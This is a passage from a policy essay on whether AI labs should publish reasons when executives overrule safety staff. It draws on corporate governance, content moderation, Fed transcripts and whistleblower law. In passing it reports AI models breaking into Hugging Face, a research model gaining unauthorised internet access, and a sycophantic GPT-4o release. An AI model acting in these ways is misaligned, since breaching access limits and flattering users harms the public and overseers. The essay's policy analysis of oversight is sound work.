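- If all other work stops while executives write and specialists read, the gap between releases grows from six weeks to eight. The company goes from about 8.7 releases a year (52 ÷ 6) to 6.5 (52 ÷ 8), a fall of a quarter.
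- If engineers keep working on the next model, the company still releases one every six weeks, and each arrives two weeks later than it would have.
- If only one release in four involves an override, the average delay is three and a half days (14 ÷ 4).

Engineers would probably keep working, because the chief executive would write the memo. Two weeks is also generous, since a British minister can sign a direction within a day and trial reviews at the nuclear regulator took 7.5 business days.

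The wait would matter most when executives compared it with the delay safety staff wanted. In the hypothetical release whose filter let through 4% of attacks, the staff asked for three weeks. If justifying the decision to overrule them took two weeks, the model would come out only one week sooner. If they had asked for ten days, overruling them would take longer than agreeing. An executive in that case would give in to a weak objection as readily as to a strong one. A law could avoid this by letting the company release the model as soon as the chief executive had signed the reasons, with specialists reading them afterwards.

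Labs have recently accepted delays at least this long for other purposes. In August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios described a two-week pause in some of this training. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI also stopped training and testing its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

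These delays show that the companies can withstand losing two weeks, even while racing competitors. But the delays were to training, and delaying training may not delay a release. OpenAI released Astra 16 days after announcing the August pause. The companies also chose the dates themselves and used the time to fix things, whereas a justification step would produce only a document. An executive who accepted a six-week delay for better security could still reasonably object to a two-week delay for a memo.

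eWeek reports that OpenAI's new, ongoing monitoring of models in development also increases the computing power needed by roughly 20%. On the same machines, a ten-week training run would take about twelve weeks with monitoring.

A duty to publish reasons would add to the reports that California, New York and the European Union already require. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS 1993), an official body that advises agencies on procedure, warned that review requirements that each make sense can together cause delay and circumvention. OpenAI already uses one model report to satisfy both Californian and European rules, and lawmakers could let companies add their reasons for an override to such a report.

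### Ways around the duty

Having to explain itself is unlikely to make a lab stop releasing models. The lab is more likely to move its activity to wherever the duty doesn't apply, as Mashaw and Harfst believe the car agency did.

The most worrying way to avoid publishing reasons is to use a model internally, because a duty that began only at public release wouldn't apply. A company whose safety staff opposed a launch could give the model to its own engineers for six months without having to explain the decision to anyone. Unreleased models can still do harm, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did.

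A lab could also avoid giving reasons by calling a launch a limited preview. It could start with a few thousand customers and keep adding more until the preview had millions of users. McGarity describes agencies doing something similar with "interim final" rules, which take effect immediately, before the public has commented. The agency promises to consider comments and issue a proper rule later, but it may never do so.

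Some previews would be a good result, though. In the imagined launch of a hacking model, the safety staff wanted the company to start with vetted security firms. If the duty led the chief executive to do that, the staff would have got what they asked for. The law would need to cover previews that were no longer small, perhaps by applying once a model had 10,000 outside users, whatever the company called the launch.

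The easiest way for a company to avoid publishing reasons is to avoid recording concerns as objections. A manager could ask testers to raise problems by phone or describe them as "open questions", leaving no objection on record to overrule. Asking every reviewer about unresolved concerns before launch would make this harder, because someone would have to give a false answer to hide one. The company could still choose reviewers who rarely have concerns.

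Agencies seem to have used informal routes less than McGarity feared. Yackee and Yackee found no general shift at the Interior Department towards orders, press releases or rules issued without public comment. They also cite Connor Raso, who studied five other agencies from 1996 to 2006 and found an average of about one significant guidance document for every 12 formal rules. But agencies have a strong reason to keep using formal rules, because guidance generally doesn't bind anybody. A lab would give up less by avoiding the formal route, because it gets much of a model's value from internal use or sales to selected customers.

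### When caution needs reasons too

Lawmakers could make the duty more even-handed by requiring reasons for every deployment decision, including decisions to withhold, restrict or withdraw a model. But that could slow down a company trying to be careful. If OpenAI had needed two weeks to justify withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, people would have kept using it in the meantime.

Strict review could also delay small repairs. The Environmental Protection Agency must re-examine its main air-quality standards every five years, but McGarity says it has rarely finished on time unless somebody sued. A lab that had to write a full justification for each change to a safety filter might not fix a leaky one until its next model.

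Withdrawing a model can also hurt people. A hospital may have built its record-keeping around the model, and a security firm may need it to find flaws before criminals do. A sensible rule would therefore let a company restrict or withdraw a model immediately and explain why within, say, 30 days, the time California allows for justifying a change to a safety framework. Reasons a company writes afterwards will be more self-serving, but they would still be useful. For example, a month after scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI could have told customers in a short note which standard the model had missed and by how much.

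## Do published reasons turn into boilerplate?

A note like that helps customers only if the company names the standard and the shortfall. OpenAI told the public that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", which it could say of any model it scrapped. This is *boilerplate*, standard wording that satisfies a disclosure rule but would fit almost any decision. Opponents of a duty to publish reasons expect labs to use it every time they overrule a safety objection. Companies in other fields have had to explain themselves in public for decades, and researchers have counted how often they did it properly.

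### British companies that broke the code

Companies listed in London must follow a corporate governance code or explain publicly why they don't. *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2005) examines how 245 large non-financial companies used this choice between December 1998 and June 2004. It covers 1,286 sets of annual disclosures and eight provisions, such as having different people as chairman and chief executive. Companies complied in 8,712 of 10,288 cases, which left 1,576 departures to explain.

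The researchers sorted the departures into three groups. To count as specific, an explanation had to mention something checkable about the company's own circumstances.

| Explanation | Example | Rough share of departures |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 17% |
| General | Rentokil Initial's board believed that long contracts for directors were "in the best interests of the company" | 60% |
| Specific | BBA hadn't chosen a senior independent director because three new non-executives had joined within the year and the board needed time to settle | 20% |

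This test was lenient, since a specific explanation passed even if the reason was bad. Companies gave specific reasons more than 40% of the time when they lacked a senior independent director, but only 14% of the time when they broke the rule on nomination committees. In the published version of the study, Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) also report that companies often relied on standard explanations.

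Individual companies seldom improved their explanations. Most repeated the same one every year until they complied. Arcot and colleagues think this happened because shareholders pushed for compliance and ignored the explanations. Morrisons, a supermarket chain, broke six of the eight provisions and explained itself badly or not at all, and shareholders apparently didn't mind while business was good. In 2004 it bought a rival and issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history. Shareholders pressed it into appointing its first non-executive directors only after that.

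Investors might have benefited from reading the explanations earlier. Shares in companies that complied or gave specific reasons returned about 5% a year more than shares in the rest. Well-run companies are likely to find it easier to explain what they are doing, so good explanations would have helped investors find them, but probably didn't cause the higher returns.

Explanations seem to have improved since then. *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012) reports that the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which maintains the code, looked informally at about 60 annual reports and found some of the explanations "perfunctory". It also cites a survey by the accountants Grant Thornton, which found that two-thirds of the large companies that didn't fully comply explained why in meaningful detail. The Accountant reported that a later FRC review still found many examples of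 boilerplate. The FRC (2025) said that 25 of the 100 companies it reviewed disclosed a departure from the code, and that these companies were "increasingly" giving clear explanations that fitted their circumstances.

But nobody has measured this improvement consistently. Arcot and colleagues counted departures, Grant Thornton counted companies, and the FRC's announcement gives no number for the bad explanations. The FRC also wants companies to see explaining as respectable, so it has a reason to be encouraging. Even so, a regulator that reads a sample of explanations every year and publishes good examples probably does more to improve them than shareholders who don't read them.

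### Forty explanations a second

Online platforms in the European Union must give reasons far more often. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or restricts a post must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, which law or rule the post broke and why, and how to appeal. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) considers this the most developed example of a required record for individual decisions. Since September 2023, platforms have also had to send the statements to a public database.

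The eight largest social media platforms filed 353 million statements in the database's first 100 days, according to Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci's *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023). That is about 40 a second, so people can have written at most a tiny share of them individually.

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 99.8% of 131 million statements from November 2023 cited the platform's own terms and not a law. A statement that cites the terms can still be informative, because they already ban most illegal content and the platform could explain exactly which term a user broke, but platforms mostly don't explain this. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) summarises later research, which found that the free-text explanations are often formulaic, that platforms seldom fill in the optional fields, and that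 nearly half the platforms in one study gave no meaningful information beyond the label the form requires.

Making fewer decisions didn't lead to better explanations either. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) examined 156 million statements of reasons for moderation decisions from two months. TikTok took nearly 350 times as many actions per user as X, but X's reasons were no more detailed.

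The form's design may explain some of the boilerplate. A platform must choose one of 17 categories, including "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Ranucci and colleagues point out that this category has its own sub-headings for nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with categories such as the protection of minors. A platform can often truthfully choose either the specific category or the vague one, and the vague one is safer.

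Ranucci and colleagues also had a language model sort 447 policy documents from 31 services into the same categories. Its most common label was "other violation", at 21%, even though the model faced no legal risk. This is weak evidence, because in a test sample a human checker agreed with only about 30% of the model's labels and just 12% of its "other violation" labels. The overlap in the form is easier to verify because anyone can read the form.

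A regulator designing a form for overruled safety objections could easily make the same mistake. If one of the boxes read "remaining risk judged acceptable", most companies would tick it.

### Warnings about things that have already happened

American listed companies have had to describe their main risks in their annual reports since late 2005. A company that has warned investors about a risk is harder to sue over it, so its lawyers have reason to add every risk they can think of and little reason to remove any. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence found in 2017 that the median annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. Risk factors were one of three topics that accounted for almost all the growth. The reports also became more repetitive and less specific.

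Specific warnings are still useful. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, scored how specific each company's risk section was. They used software to count names of people, places and organisations, percentages, sums of money, dates and times, then divided the total by the number of words. Investors reacted more strongly to reports with higher scores, and financial analysts assessed those companies' risks better.

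The vague memo about the invented release ("we judged the remaining risk acceptable") would score zero on this measure, because its 22 words include no names or figures. But a company that knew about the measure could raise a memo's score by adding irrelevant dates and names.

Companies can also use a general warning to hide a specific fact. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle a case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The agency alleged that for more than two years Facebook had told investors that someone might misuse its users' data, when it knew that a developer already had. An AI company could do much the same by warning that "determined users may try to bypass our safeguards" when its own testers have already succeeded.

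### The safety case for an aircraft that caught fire

Engineers in dangerous industries often have to produce a safety case, which is more demanding than a list of risks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case to these industries. A safety case needs evidence, so it ought to be harder to fill with boilerplate.

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades. The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

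The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod that should have identified the danger. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", while giving the Ministry of Defence the impression that it had finished the work. QinetiQ, a defence technology company hired by the ministry as an independent adviser, approved the safety case without reading BAE's reports. Almost everyone involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for so long was safe.

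Haddon-Cave thought that many other safety cases had similar faults. They were too long, outside consultants wrote them, and the writers tried to prove that a system was safe instead of looking for ways it might not be. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" and have the people who operate the equipment write short ones.

We can't estimate how many safety cases are empty from one that failed before a fatal crash. But the Nimrod safety case had expert authors and a paid reviewer, and it was a single document about one type of aircraft, so the volume of work can't explain its failure. Anyone who had counted the unresolved hazards in the reports would have seen the problem.

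### What AI companies publish

Outsiders who grade AI companies' safety documents mostly find them incomplete. In an assessment published by the nonprofit SaferAI in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, taken largely from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company could have scored 52% by copying the best practice from each of its rivals.

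System cards and similar reports were also uneven. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, reported in July 2025 that only three of the seven companies it assessed had published substantial tests for capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing its model card. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an academic project, gave companies an average score of 40 out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 the year before. It had also changed its questions, so the drop may not mean that companies became more secretive.

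The assessors finished these scores about a year ago, before California's law took effect, but the Midas Project's complaint about the Astra models suggests that the law hasn't settled the matter. The assessors also mostly checked whether companies had covered a subject, so a card could include every test without explaining why leadership thought the results were good enough.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in autumn 2026. In an essay for the Atlantic, he wrote that the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson is one former employee, but he is well placed to know how much thought goes into such reports.

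The guidelines on safety cases that OpenAI published in September 2026 are a serious attempt to avoid a paper exercise. They cover training, and the company was still putting them into practice when it published them. A Chinese news summary, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the review should work:

1. The team responsible for a training run writes the safety case.
2. Another team member writes a "dissent report", which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk.
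3. The training team responds to that report.
4. Senior leaders review the safety case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
5. Internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee can see the documents, and auditors get enough access to check whether the claims are true.

This procedure would have required QinetiQ to read the reports. The head of safety can also veto training, while the Safety Advisory Group has no veto over releases.

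The dissent report is the most useful part for a duty to publish reasons, because it forces the training team to answer specific criticism. But the dissenter is assigned to disagree, like the devil's advocates in Nemeth's experiments, who prompted fewer new ideas than sincere critics. The dissenter also works for the company. According to the open letter by Korbak and colleagues, one of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed in October had co-led its safety-case programme. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the next person to write a dissent report will probably think about them.

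### Reasons that nobody at the company holds

Until recently, a specific and well-organised memo was decent evidence that somebody had thought about the decision, because it took effort to write. Language models have made that effort unnecessary. A chief executive could give a model the test results, the safety group's objection and the decision to launch, and a minute later have a four-page memo that cites the right figures and answers every point. The memo would pass Arcot and colleagues' test and score well on Hope, Hu and Lu's measure, even if the chief executive had decided for other reasons and read only the first page.

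Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case used to be enough to show that its writers understood the system. It no longer is, because companies work under time pressure and AI can produce documents that look coherent without anyone understanding them.

Their remedy is a *Personal Understanding Statement*, in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make this decision and provides evidence for the claim. The decision-maker has to be able to:

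- trace how the main conclusions follow from the evidence;
- explain the argument in their own words;
- predict how it would hold up if circumstances changed;
- suggest ways it might be wrong;
- work out how it would have to change to support the decision.

Suppose the chief executive in the invented release, where the filter let through 4% of attacks, had to take a test like this. An examiner could ask what would happen to the argument if the rival withdrew its model tomorrow. An executive who had really relied on the rival's model would see that the main reason for not waiting had gone, while one who had only signed the memo might talk about monitoring instead.

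Barrett and colleagues don't expect one person to understand everything, so they ask the decision-maker to list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. If it does, the decision-maker must learn more, give good reasons for trusting someone who understands it, or decline to decide. An executive who overrules a safety group would find this awkward, because the people they would normally trust on the subject are the ones who disagree. The executive would have to name someone else and explain why that person's judgment was better.

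The method also includes questions for finding documents that seem convincing only because they leave out awkward facts. One asks whether dissenting experts' views are "represented or smoothed away". A language model asked for a persuasive memo could easily smooth them away. Barrett and colleagues also want decision-makers to record and investigate any unease. This might have helped with the GPT-4o update that testers thought was slightly off.

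So far, though, the method is mostly a design. Barrett and colleagues tried it on two scenarios. In one, a fictional robotics company was deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work beside people. The other examined the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nobody has yet taken the tests they devised for decision-makers, so it isn't clear whether the tests can distinguish an executive who understands a decision from one whose staff briefed them well. A language model could also write the Personal Understanding Statement, so the most promising tests make people defend a decision without AI assistance, preferably aloud.

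A specific memo would still be useful to outsiders even if a machine wrote all of it, because critics could check its figure for the rival's filter. But language models make it less likely that writing the memo would get the chief executive to think.

### Would overrides be any different?

Supporters of the duty can point out that overrides are much rarer than deleted posts. If a lab followed OpenAI's planned schedule of eight or nine releases a year, and leadership overruled a formal objection to one in four, it would write about two memos a year, which a chief executive has time to do properly.

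But having few decisions to explain doesn't guarantee good reasons. With hardly anybody reading, most of the British companies' explanations were missing or empty, even though each company had only about 1.2 departures to explain in a typical year.

A wide trigger would also make overrides more common. Suppose a company asks 30 reviewers before every launch whether they have unresolved concerns, and each has a 10% chance of saying yes. The average launch would have three concerns, and about 4% of launches would have none (0.9³⁰). That comes to roughly 26 concerns a year, enough for a company to start using a template. A better rule would require a sentence or two in reply to each concern and reserve the signed memo for an objection from the head of safety or a formal safety body.

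It helps that overrides are rare, but it matters more that someone has already made the opposing case. When Rentokil Initial's board wrote that long contracts were in the company's best interests, nobody had published an argument against them. An executive who overrules a safety group has to reply to particular people and the evidence they cited. "We judged the remaining risk acceptable" looks much worse directly below "80 of 2,000 attacks got through, and our limit is 1%". The American drug regulator's memos are often informative for the same reason.

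That advantage disappears if the company publishes only its reply. A law should therefore require the company to publish the objection with the reply, or a summary of the objection that the objectors accept as fair. The company would have to remove some details, such as how the attacks worked, but could usually leave in the failure rate, the limit and the length of the delay staff wanted.

A company might also find one respectable reason and use it every time. For example, "A rival already sells a comparable model" could be true of nearly every launch in a close race. Arcot and colleagues noticed repetition by reading several years of reports from the same companies. A regulator that kept the memos could do the same, and ask what evidence the company had this time.

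Before publication, the company could also ask the objectors whether its reply addresses their objection. They wouldn't have to agree with the decision, and a "no" wouldn't stop the release, but the company would have to publish that answer.

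## Would publication make safety staff less candid?

Objectors who comment publicly on their employer's reply still have to work there afterwards. Opponents of the duty expect many of them to object less, or more politely, to avoid that situation. In the invented release where 80 of 2,000 test attacks got through, a tester writing privately might say, "This filter doesn't work and someone will get hurt." If the company might publish the memo, or a victim's lawyer might read it to a jury, the tester could instead write that "there is scope to improve the filter's robustness". A manager might suggest that wording or ask for a phone call instead, and the chief executive would then know less about the risk than without the duty.

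### The transcripts the Fed kept

The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay and later did the same for new meetings. Greenspan had warned that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers could test his warning because the transcripts covered years when members thought nobody outside would ever read their words.

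*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) compared how Fed committee members responded to Greenspan's proposed interest rate before and after 1993. It found that members became less likely to disagree aloud, even after allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts. It found no effect of the transcripts' release on votes, which makes sense because the Fed had always published those.

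*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) gives raw counts from the same data. Voting members voiced disagreement 48 times out of 325 (15%) between 1989 and 1992, and 27 out of 320 (8%) between 1994 and 1997. But dissenting votes fell faster, from 35 to 13. Votes were public throughout, so something besides the transcripts was probably also making members agree more. Gardner and Woolley (2017) suggest that new members were more moderate and that Greenspan may have sought more agreement.

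Swank and colleagues think the real debate moved out of the committee's meetings. Laurence Meyer, who became a Federal Reserve governor in 1996, wrote that the governors talked the day before each meeting and had "a much truer give-and-take" then. The regional presidents weren't at these talks. Meyer arrived after the publication policy changed, so his memoir can't show that publication caused them. But a lab's staff could move an argument into a private chat even more easily.

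Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, found a benefit as well as a cost. They used software to analyse what the 19 members serving in late 1993 said between 1989 and 1997. In the policy discussion, the average member used about 30% more words after the change but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions, which suggests more prepared speeches and less conversation.

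Those averages could partly reflect a changing economy or the Fed's decision to start lightly editing the transcripts. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers, who still had reputations to make, with veterans. The table shows how much more newcomers changed than those with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before publication.

| | Discussion of the economy, which members prepare for | Discussion of policy, where members react to the chairman |
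|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear difference | −52% |
| Topics | Less like their colleagues' | Narrower, and by one measure more like their colleagues' |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more and then said less during the debate. Hansen and colleagues also estimate that newcomers became more likely to go along with Greenspan, although this result wasn't statistically significant when they used Meade and Stasavage's direct coding of dissent.

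To compare the effects of conformity and better preparation, Hansen and colleagues measured how well the topics each member raised predicted what others discussed later. By this measure, newcomers gained influence, including over Greenspan. The researchers conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. However, a member can influence the discussion without being right.

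In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) used 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008 to try to measure whether members were right. Governors' rate of disagreement with the chairman fell from 29% to about 19%, and regional presidents' rate fell by about four percentage points. Yet members became more likely overall to recommend the right policy, mainly because they suppressed their personal leanings towards high or low interest rates to look competent and unbiased. Publication improved recommendations in recessions but worsened them in booms. The researchers had to infer the right policy from a statistical model, so the finding about accuracy is less secure than the fall in disagreement.

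Gardner and Woolley counted sentences containing words associated with reasoning in every transcript from 1978 to 2007. The share rose from 14.3% before publication to 18.6% after it, but the rise began when Greenspan took over in 1987. Once they allowed for who was in charge, publication made no significant difference. But counting reasoning words can't detect objections that people chose not to raise.

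Fed officials also had unusually secure jobs. A governor's full term lasts 14 years, and Greenspan couldn't dismiss a colleague for disagreeing. A lab can dismiss a tester quickly, so publication might silence testers more than it silenced Fed officials. But testers write much of their advice in advance, and at the Fed, publication seemed to help prepared work most.

A lab could therefore publish the test report and keep the meeting about it private. Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, recommended a similar split to the Bank of England in 2014. According to Kathleen Hays, he proposed that the Bank wait several years before publishing transcripts of the second day of each policy meeting, and keep the first day's debate private.

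### Private advice, public reasons

American law makes a similar distinction for government agencies. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request official documents, but agencies can usually withhold advice staff gave before a decision. Sears, the department store chain, tested this in the 1970s by asking the National Labor Relations Board for memos about whether to prosecute complaints against employers and unions.

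In *NLRB v. Sears* (1975), Justice Byron White held that the National Labor Relations Board had to release memos that closed a case, because they explained a final decision. It could withhold memos that told an office to go ahead with a case, because those decisions only began the litigation. White accepted that staff might soften their advice if they expected the public to read it, but he saw no such danger in publishing the reasons for a finished decision. He offered little evidence about staff beyond an appeal to "human experience" from the court's ruling against Richard Nixon the year before.

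Under the *Sears* rule, a lab would publish the chief executive's reasons and keep the safety group's memo private. White added that a staff memo becomes public if the agency expressly adopts it as its explanation, so staff advice may be published when the agency follows it but stays secret when the agency rejects it. This works badly for overrides, because the public would read "we judged the remaining risk acceptable" without the memo that makes that judgment look weak. Congress solved this problem for new drugs by requiring the Food and Drug Administration to publish its staff's reviews.

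The privilege generally protects opinions but not bare facts. A lab could make the same distinction by publishing the 4% failure rate, the 1% limit and the request for three weeks, while keeping the tester's blunter remarks private.

Companies don't have this privilege, and a court can already order them to hand over internal memos in a lawsuit. But they can claim confidentiality for legal advice, so a company worried about disclosure might ask its lawyers to commission safety reviews. Courts wouldn't always accept the claim, but staff would soon learn to send their doubts to the legal department.

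### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI said on October 1, 2026, that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) noted that all three had regularly posted about AI safety in recent weeks. Eight days later, the company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but didn't explain what each had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

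The researchers give a different account of each case:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and checked with his managers. According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
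- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked for the access to end, the IT department failed to remove it, and she later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak and colleagues also deny leaking a story about less monitorable models to the press. They warn that if conduct that was normal a month earlier can now get people fired, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." They ask the company to clarify how employees may work with outside safety groups.

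Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may have good reasons to dismiss people who share confidential material, and privacy may stop it from describing the evidence. None of the three says that OpenAI fired them for formally opposing a release. They also have an obvious interest in being believed, and in their letter they predict a chilling effect but don't measure one. Many OpenAI staff spoke up before the dismissals. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 of them signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

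But whoever was right, a tester might avoid writing a frank memo just because they fear the company could later call the memo, or a conversation about it, a breach of trust. OpenAI's vague explanation probably made this fear worse, because staff couldn't learn from it which behaviour to avoid.

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff trying to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He said the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. Those departments might want the same influence over safety objections that would be published, so a law would need to stop managers from editing the objections, as the drug law does for scientists' reviews.

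David Robinson criticized OpenAI's rushed launches in an essay when he resigned. Readers would have learned more from warnings attached to particular launches, but only if he had felt able to write them while he worked there.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53 bars AI developers from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers, if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem.

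If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

A safety objection to a manager can therefore count as a protected report, but many won't. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law may not protect a tester who objects that a chatbot is flattering vulnerable users, and it may not protect contractors either. It also doesn't list journalists or private evaluators such as METR among the people employees can report to. Even if Korbak's account is accurate, SB 53 might not protect his conversations with METR.

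The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people and smaller dangers. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and it would apply to substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of casualties. Workers could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and companies couldn't use employment contracts to waive these rights. The bill would protect reports to regulators, Congress and managers, but still not ordinary conversations with outside evaluators. It lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

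Both measures focus on serious danger or lawbreaking, but many useful objections concern less serious problems. Staff may be right to ask for a three-week delay even if the release would be legal and would probably go well. A law requiring companies to answer objections should also bar them from punishing anyone who objects in good faith.

### Objections that get an answer

Staff also keep quiet when they think objecting is pointless. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring received a reply about the release timetable, and colleagues who heard about it had little reason to send their own emails. If leadership had to answer the substance of each objection, more staff might think it worth objecting.

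A duty to publish reasons could make staff raise fewer concerns but make leadership act on a larger share of them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose staff raise 50 serious concerns a year and leadership acts on one in ten, which leads to five changes. If the duty reduced the concerns raised to 40 but leadership acted on one in five, there would be eight changes. At that rate, the duty would reduce the number of changes only if staff raised fewer than 25 concerns. This ignores the quality of the objections, which could fall if everybody wrote them in careful language.

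No study has measured whether publication makes safety staff at AI labs less candid. British ministerial directions are somewhat encouraging, because permanent secretaries ask for them partly to protect themselves. The American nuclear regulator is a less encouraging case, because many of its staff fear that filing a dissent will harm their careers, even though management has to reply. The difference between the two probably depends less on publication than on what happens to the objector afterwards.

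An audience can also encourage people to speak. Iaryczower and colleagues found that after 1993 the Fed's regional presidents became more responsive to unemployment in their own districts, perhaps because people there could now learn what the presidents had said. Safety researchers have an outside audience too, including future employers who admire caution. Some might start writing objections for that audience, exaggerating a danger or opposing a release to look wise if it went wrong. A lab could discourage this by asking them to state which test result worried them and what would change their minds.

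### Names, delays and the objector's choice

Lawmakers could protect objectors by requiring companies to publish their reasons but not the objector's name or memo. The company should still publish the facts and the recommendation from the memo, since readers would struggle to judge its reasons without them. Anonymity would shield a junior tester from angry customers and strangers online, but not from the chief executive, who has already read the objection and is the person most able to punish its author. In a small team, colleagues will also often guess who wrote a memo from its subject alone.

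Publishing after a delay would protect release plans and weak filters better than it would protect candour. The Fed waits five years to publish transcripts of its policy meetings, and the Bank of England waits eight. Gardner and Woolley think the Fed's delay was enough to protect its discussions, but Hansen and colleagues found conformity among newcomers despite the same delay. An AI lab couldn't wait nearly that long. OpenAI planned to release models about six weeks apart in autumn 2026, so after five years the public would be reading about a model that dozens of others had replaced. A delay of a few months would give engineers time to fix a filter, but the objector would probably still work for the same boss.

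Letting the objector decide whether to publish seems fairest, and it gives the objector some leverage. A tester could say, "I'll agree to keep this private if you restrict access for three weeks." But managers could press the tester to agree without offering anything in return, and a refusal would look disloyal. If the choice covered the whole record, a company could also hide its overrides by persuading enough objectors to keep them private.

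The objector should therefore decide only whether to add their name, release the full memo or attach a comment. The company would publish the test results, the recommendation and its own reasons on a fixed date, even if the objector disagreed. A regulator could receive the memo in confidence and check that the company hadn't softened the warning in its published summary.

None of this would keep a head of safety anonymous when they ask for a signed order before a release, because everyone knows who holds the job. British permanent secretaries accept the same exposure, but they can point to a rule that requires them to object. A head of safety would be better protected if the law required them to ask for the order whenever a model breached one of the company's own limits, because asking would then be a routine part of the job.

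## Could the law compel these reasons, and who would judge them?

Requiring a company to publish the chief executive's answer when the head of safety asks for a signed order would regulate speech, whereas requiring only the request would regulate conduct inside the company. In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it, so a lab that disliked the publication requirement would probably challenge it on that ground.

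### When the government can make a company speak

Judges normally apply "strict scrutiny" to a law that compels speech, which means the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and burdens speech no more than necessary. The government usually loses. But companies have less protection when they are selling something.

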